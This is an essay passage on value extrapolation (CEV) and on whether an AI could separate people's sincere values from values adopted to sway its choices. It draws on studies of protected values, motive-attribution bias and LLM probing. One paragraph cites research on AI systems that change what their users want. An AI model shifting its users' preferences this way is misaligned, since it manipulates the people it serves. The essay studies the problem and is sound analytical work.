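Governments that add up what people care about had a version of Ben's problem long before anyone proposed CEV. An official who wants to know how much a forest is worth to the public may ask people what they would pay to save it. If one person answers that no amount of money could make up for losing it, the average is infinite, whatever everyone else says. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) calls a value protected if its holder refuses to trade it for any benefit. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often claim protected values as a ploy. But people also express them in surveys, where they have less to gain, and Baron and Leshner suspected that many of these people hadn't thought hard enough about possible exceptions.

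In their first experiment, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students, including cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest and electing a politician who had made racist comments. On average, the students called 57% of them unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make these actions acceptable and invited them to change their answers. They could think of such benefits for about half of their protected values, but changed their answer in only 23% of those cases, so they gave up about 10% of their protected values overall.

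Oddly, many students named a benefit that would justify an action but still maintained that no benefit could. They may have regarded their own examples as too far-fetched to count. In the second experiment, Baron and Leshner gave 50 people on the internet a list of possible exceptions and reasons for refusing. People said in only 38% of cases that they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable. In later experiments, people expressed fewer protected values when the harm was smaller or less likely, although people tend to claim that amounts make no difference. Baron and Leshner conclude that such values are unstable and open to challenge.

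The first experiment is a mild test of that conclusion. The students earned $3 for a 20-minute interview, and the interviewer more or less told them in her request what she hoped to hear. No group simply answered the questions twice, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts that would have occurred anyway. On the other hand, a procedure that let people think for years might have much more effect than an interview.

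A search for exceptions would be most useful against people who claim that nothing could outweigh what they want. It would do little about Ana, because she has never claimed this. She can agree that she would accept M if it came with a cure for cancer. The AI is offering M without the cure, and she can still rate that at 0.

Extrapolation may more easily remove commitments that depend on false beliefs. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron argues that reflection can weaken goals that people try to impose on others regardless of the others' true interests, because these goals often accompany values that rest on false beliefs. Belief in the stories about ruined towns would be an example, but the argument doesn't apply if all of Ana's beliefs are true.

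### When people trade what they called sacred

Negotiation researchers also call an issue "pseudo-sacred" when people say they won't trade it but will in the right circumstances. Sincere people make deals too, so a deal doesn't show that someone was bluffing. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who are outraged at trading a sacred value for money often accept the trade once someone redescribes it as a routine decision or as a tragic choice, in which each option sacrifices something sacred.

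Gibson (2011), in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, warns negotiators that accepting a material compromise doesn't necessarily mean that a party has given up an ultimate value or never had one. A family that sells its ancestral land to pay for a child's operation may care about the land as much as before. Ana might likewise accept M if refusing meant someone she loved would die. Her acceptance wouldn't show that she had only pretended to feel contempt, or that reflection had removed it.

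Holding out is no better as a sign of sincerity, since a vow can also make someone hold out. The effect of redescription also makes an extrapolation procedure harder to design. If Ana drops her objection to M after an AI calls M a tragic necessity, she may have seen something true about her situation, or the AI may just have found wording that sways her.

### What a closer test would need

The people in these experiments were trying to win a debate, finish an essay or answer questions. None of them was trying to change what they wanted for its own sake, so the experiments can't show how often someone with Ana's plan would succeed. Her determination might help, since she can keep going for years, but it might also get in her way, because whenever she notices a twinge of contempt for M she can remind herself why it is there.

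Researchers could test this by offering volunteers money over several months for coming to dislike something they now quite like. Volunteers could try to fake whatever sign of dislike earned the payments, so the important measurement would be whether they spent their own money to avoid the thing after the payments stopped. A second group, paid the same amount only to argue against the thing, would show whether trying to change one's values has an effect beyond persuading oneself by arguing.

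The researchers would then need some volunteers to reflect, with accurate information, the best arguments on both sides and plenty of time, and others only to wait. If the dislike faded equally in both groups, it would have worn off without the help of reflection. If it lasted in both, a defender of CEV could still reply that a few months of good arguments are a poor substitute for the fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky had in mind.

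## Whether a procedure could tell sincere values from strategic ones

Suppose an AI can read Ana's mind and has a full record of her life, including her letters and her friends' memories of her. If its designers want it to discount values that people adopted for advantage, they still have to tell it what to look for.

### Telling Ana that M is coming

The AI could start by predicting how Ana would react to the news that M will happen whatever she feels about it. If she has been bluffing, she will be fairly content, and the AI will see that her claims don't match her motives. If she has made a vow, she may be embarrassed to break it, but she will settle for M because holding out can no longer win her anything. The AI will then find that she planned not to yield because she likes X and hoped the plan would help her get it.

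If Ana has come to despise M, the news will make her miserable. If she also endorses her contempt, she will be angry with the AI for ignoring it. Neither reaction shows that anything is wrong, since anyone who sincerely despised M would react the same way.

Suppose a woman named Eva moved to a new town for a job, without having heard of the AI, and her neighbours happened to be the people Ana sought out. Eva made the same friends, read the same books, and now despises M for the same reasons and to the same degree. Any test based only on their present motives must treat the two women alike. Ana's memory of her scheme could distinguish her from Eva, but it isn't part of her motive, and she could forget it and despise M just as much. The AI would then need a record of her life to tell them apart, because a readout of her mind would no longer contain the difference.

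### Cancelling the change

Under Armstrong's post, a commenter suspected that people could game any scheme that ignored the causal origins of their utility functions. Someone replied that considering all causal origins would be too broad, since evolution also shaped our values. They suggested that the AI cancel only the effects of decisions people made because they expected those decisions to influence its choice.

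When the AI applies this causal test to Ana, it examines why she sought out her friends, finds that she expected her contempt to win her X, and cancels the contempt. It must then replace the cancelled rating, and the natural candidate is the no-incentive counterfactual, which is what a person would have valued had they expected no bargaining gain from valuing it. The AI imagines that Ana reads about its method on the same day but sees no advantage in despising M. In that case she never seeks out people who despise compromise, so her rating of M stays at 0.6 and M beats X.

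Eva would have taken the job anyway, so her rating stays at 0. The rating of the woman who learned what M would do to a place she loves also stays at 0. The test can therefore distinguish between people whose present motives are identical.

The procedure works best on one value at a time. Suppose Ana's new friends also got her into hiking. She met them only because of her scheme, so an AI that replayed her whole life without the incentive would remove her interest in hiking too. But if the AI considers that interest separately, she keeps it, because she never expected to gain anything from liking hiking.

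*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a similar comparison for the reverse problem, in which an AI changes what its users want. It defines a person's "natural reward evolution" as the way their preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. The paper acknowledges that an AI tied to this baseline could no longer help people improve their values. For instance, if an AI had told the woman about the place she loves, removing the AI from her history would raise her rating of M again. The no-incentive counterfactual removes only the hope of gain, so it does not change her opinion.

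The same paper adapts an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an AI persuades him to become one, he will hate it, but an AI that keeps judging his life by his original ambition will keep him writing. Ana would be in a similar position under M. The counterfactual shows what she would have valued, but she would have to live with the outcome as the person she is now.

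### Expecting a lottery

Another reply in the thread offers an "easy" way to do the cancelling. The AI works out what people would have valued if everyone had believed it would choose a person at random and do whatever that person wanted most. Only people's favourite outcomes matter under this rule, known as random dictatorship, so Ana's rating of M would make no difference and she would have no reason to change it. The AI then combines the values people would have had, using its usual method.

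Actually holding the lottery would give Ana and Ben a coin toss between X and Y, though by their original values both would prefer M. Armstrong says in the thread that no method can both remove the incentive to lie and always avoid outcomes that everyone would trade for something better. The proposal is meant to get around this by using an imagined lottery to work out people's values, without holding a real one.

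The delegates in Bostrom's proposed parliament also believe in a lottery that never takes place, and one reader saw how this could backfire. Suppose 88 of 100 delegates agree that one option would be terrible but split equally among eight good ones. Because they believe in the lottery, they see no need to unite behind a single option. Each good option gets 11 votes, and the terrible one wins with the remaining 12.

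Imagining that people believed in a lottery could also distort their values. Suppose Ben originally rated M at 0.3. He expected the AI to choose M, so he taught himself to like it in order to be happy with the result, and he now rates it at 0.7. He wasn't trying to influence the AI, so the causal test leaves his new rating alone. But if he had expected a lottery, he would have had no reason to prepare himself for M. The AI would therefore reset his rating to 0.3, and even with Ana's 0.6 restored, M's total would be only 0.9. X would win, and Ben would get 0.2 instead of the 0.7 he would now get from M.

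A lottery would also create its own incentives. Each person who shares Ana's preference for X raises its chance of winning, so she would have reason to recruit converts and to raise children who love X. If people could make deals before the draw, hating others would give them an advantage in those deals, as it does for the fanatics in Cederborg's parliament. The AI would have to imagine that people expected a draw with no deals beforehand, and it would still have to discount the recruiting.

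### Parents, allies and converts

A commenter asked how far back the AI would have to look, and whether children should benefit if a parent manipulated their utility functions in the womb. The respondent said the AI should look as far back as necessary to understand how a person's present values depend on someone's expectation of benefiting from them, but acknowledged that it was unclear whose expectation and whose benefit should count.

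For Clara, whose parents taught her to despise compromise, the result depends on whose expectations the AI removes. She expected nothing herself, so if the AI removes only her own expectations, her rating of M stays at 0 and her parents' scheme succeeds. If it removes her parents' expectations, it must imagine a different childhood for her. She might have come to rate M at 0.8 at one school and 0.3 at another. If her parents had her only to add another set of ratings to the sum, she would not have existed without the incentive, and the test gives no answer.

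Deciding whose benefit counts is just as awkward. Suppose a man trains himself to care intensely about animals because he has read that the AI gives weight to intensity. He expects the animals to benefit and expects to lose his favourite meals. A rule that cancels every change meant to influence the AI would remove his concern, though many people would admire it. His concern would survive if the rule cancelled only changes made for personal gain, but two strategists could then evade the rule by each adopting the values that would benefit the other, since neither would have acted for personal gain.

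The test can also discount the values of people who are no longer strategic. Suppose Ana's friends introduced her to a family ruined by a deal like M, and this gave her a good reason to reject M. She would never have met the family without the incentive, so the test restores her rating of 0.6 and discards what she learned along with the strategic commitment. The AI could fix this by first restoring the 0.6 and then telling the restored Ana about the family. If she then gave up M, her low rating would stand.

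This repair works for reasons that one person can explain to another. It helps less with someone who began visiting a valley because loving it would win him a larger share, and who after ten years really loves it. Describing the valley to his restored self wouldn't make that self love it. We could let the restored self spend ten years there, but then we would also have to let the restored Ana spend ten years among her friends.

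Eva could be discounted too. If some of her neighbours had hardened themselves for advantage, she would have had more tolerant neighbours in a world where nobody expected to gain, and she might never have come to despise M. The AI would discount her only if it removed everyone's expectations of gain at once, as the lottery proposal does. But if it removes each person's expectations separately, strategists can influence their neighbours' values and leave their own unchanged.

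### Close calls

Motives are rarely as simple as Ana's. Suppose an old friend had been urging her to meet the same people, so she might have met them even without the scheme. Let *r* be the chance that she would have come to despise M without any hope of gain. If the AI averages over the two possibilities, as it might average the results of different procedures, it chooses M over X only if *r* is below 1/6. An AI that was 80% sure she despised M only because of the scheme (*r* = 0.2) would still give her X.

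A careful strategist could exploit this without forging a diary, which a mind-reader might detect. She could wait for a nearly tied decision, such as a choice between two equally good jobs, one in Eva's town, and let the prospect of X settle it. Without that prospect, she would have had an even chance of taking the same job. So *r* is about 1/2, her average rating of M is 0.3, and X wins. Reading her mind more closely wouldn't help, because her other motives really didn't settle the choice.

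The AI could instead cancel any change partly motivated by the hope of gain. This would cancel her change, but it would also cancel that of someone who would almost certainly have come to despise M anyway and merely noticed the advantage along the way.

Still, the test doesn't have to be perfect. If everyone believed that the AI would cancel strategic changes, nobody would expect to gain from making one, so there would be few to cancel. Because the contempt has a downside for Ana, a test that caught her often enough would deter her even if it sometimes failed. But people who knew how the test worked might choose the strategic changes it is worst at catching.

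An AI that could see only behaviour would find the task harder still. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, study a similar problem with American health insurers, which report their customers' diagnoses to the government and receive more money for sicker customers. In their model, an insurer whose true rate of diagnoses is d\* reports the rate d that maximizes

R(d) − λc(d − d\*)

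Here R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ measures how reluctant the insurer is to exaggerate. Chang and colleagues prove that an insurer's reports can set a lower limit on λ but can't determine it, because nobody knows d\*.

In their example, one insurer has a λ, or reluctance to exaggerate, of 10 and reports a rate of 10% when the truth is 5%. Another is three times as reluctant to exaggerate and has sicker customers, so it reports about 14% when the truth is 12%. The lower limits on λ are 5 for the first insurer and 3.66 for the second, so ranking them by those limits would make the more honest insurer look less honest.

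Chang and colleagues show that the insurers can be ranked correctly by comparing how they report similar customers. This requires strong assumptions, including that the insurers face the same rewards and costs and that the records capture every relevant difference between their customers. Even from a correct ranking, an AI would learn only that Ana was more strategic than Eva. To choose between M and X, the AI needs Ana's 0.6, which corresponds to the unknown d\*.

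### The judge's own values

In a close case, the person judging what Ana would otherwise have valued may be swayed by their own values. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) described people who had changed for better or worse and asked participants whether each change reflected the person's "true self", the deepest and most essential part of their being. In one experiment, the 130 participants saw the true self more in good changes than in bad ones. In another, with 201 participants, liberals and conservatives each saw it more in changes that suited their own politics.

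Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of four bad ones. The difference was greater for alcoholism, where 65% chose the true self for a change away from it and 35% for a change towards it. For the political changes, participants rated how far the true self had emerged on a nine-point scale:

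| Participants | Liberal changes, such as from sexist to egalitarian | Conservative changes, such as from atheist to religious |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The effect of politics was much larger than in the original experiment. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* found that even misanthropes tend to believe in a good true self, as do people in three cultures that emphasize interdependence. This tendency also affects judgments closer to the ones an extrapolator would have to make. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) examines how observers' moral judgments influence what they think a person values.

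These experiments don't address what caused a change, so the bias may be weaker when a judge has good evidence about causes. But in a near tie, the judge has little evidence to correct it. A judge who admires compromise may find it obvious that the 0.6 reflected Ana's real values, while one who despises compromise may think her friends only revealed values she already held.

Yudkowsky's story about Fred may appeal to us partly because of the same tendency, since most of us would like to think that the real Fred is the one who rejects hatred as a reason to kill. Someone who shared Fred's hatred might say that he had merely picked up his scruples from his neighbours. Yudkowsky stipulates which attitude would win on reflection, but a designer with a real Fred would have to find out. An AI trained on human judgments might learn to give the answer most of us would like.

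### What AI systems can infer now

AI systems seem to have their own bias when they judge motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing for services he never provided, and who either keeps quiet or reports it. The models broadly agreed with human participants about which choices reflected well on the doctor's character. But on a six-point scale, they rated his wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, and his hostility towards the colleague 1.07 points lower.

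Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar pattern in four newer Claude models when the doctor reported the fraud. They also asked Gemma 4 12B, a smaller model, to explain in its own words why an insurance employee had reported colleagues or kept quiet. It named a hostile motive in at most 1% of answers, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% for people. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model named a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of answers. Adding an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair had little effect.

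A model like this might treat Ana's objection to M as principled until someone mentioned that she stood to gain, and then readily infer a strategic motive. But everyone who has heard of the AI's method stands to gain from some change in their values, and an AI with information about its own method can infer this. If it infers a strategic motive wherever there is a reason for one, it will do so for people like Eva as soon as they hear about the method. The causal test requires the AI to distinguish having an incentive from acting on it, which Wu and Shi's experiment didn't test.

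Asking the model for its verdict may not reveal what it has inferred, either. Wu and Shi compared Gemma's stated rating of each motive with its internal reading, which they measured using probes that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something. On their scale, 1 matches texts that state outright that someone acted from duty, and 0 matches texts that state a hostile motive. When the doctor went to the authorities, the internal reading for duty was 0.66 but the rating was 1.26. The model had few suspicions, and its ratings didn't seem to conceal them, since Wu and Shi found no clear gap for hostility or self-interest.

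We can't tell from these studies whether the models or the people were right, because the characters are fictional and have no motives beyond what the story gives them. A study of real people's values has a better standard to check against, though still an imperfect one. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a bot for about a month, sending an average of about 159 messages each. An AI then predicted from these conversations how each person would score on a questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and security.

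The AI's scores matched people's own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. It tended to overestimate how much people valued making their own choices and to underestimate how much they valued tradition. One point is a fifth of the scale's length, but Ana could win X by moving M from 0.6 to 0.49, which is only about a tenth of the length of her scale. Our imagined AI would have far more to go on than a month of casual chat, but it would need to measure her current values much more precisely than this before it could estimate what she would otherwise have valued.

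The AI also tended to treat silence as indifference. One man had rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it 2 because he had never talked about it. When he read the explanation, he began to agree with it and said he just didn't think about the subject. If an AI's account of people's values can change what they say about themselves, asking them to confirm its findings is a weak check. And even if Ana confirmed that she despises M, this wouldn't show why she came to despise it.

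To test whether an AI can tell sincere values from strategic ones, researchers would need people whose reasons for changing they already knew. They could run an experiment that offered to pay some volunteers, chosen at random, to come to dislike something. The AI would read every volunteer's messages, with any mention of payment removed, and guess who had received the offer and how each person would have felt without it. The researchers could check the first guess for each person, but the second only on average, because they couldn't observe the same person both with and without the offer.
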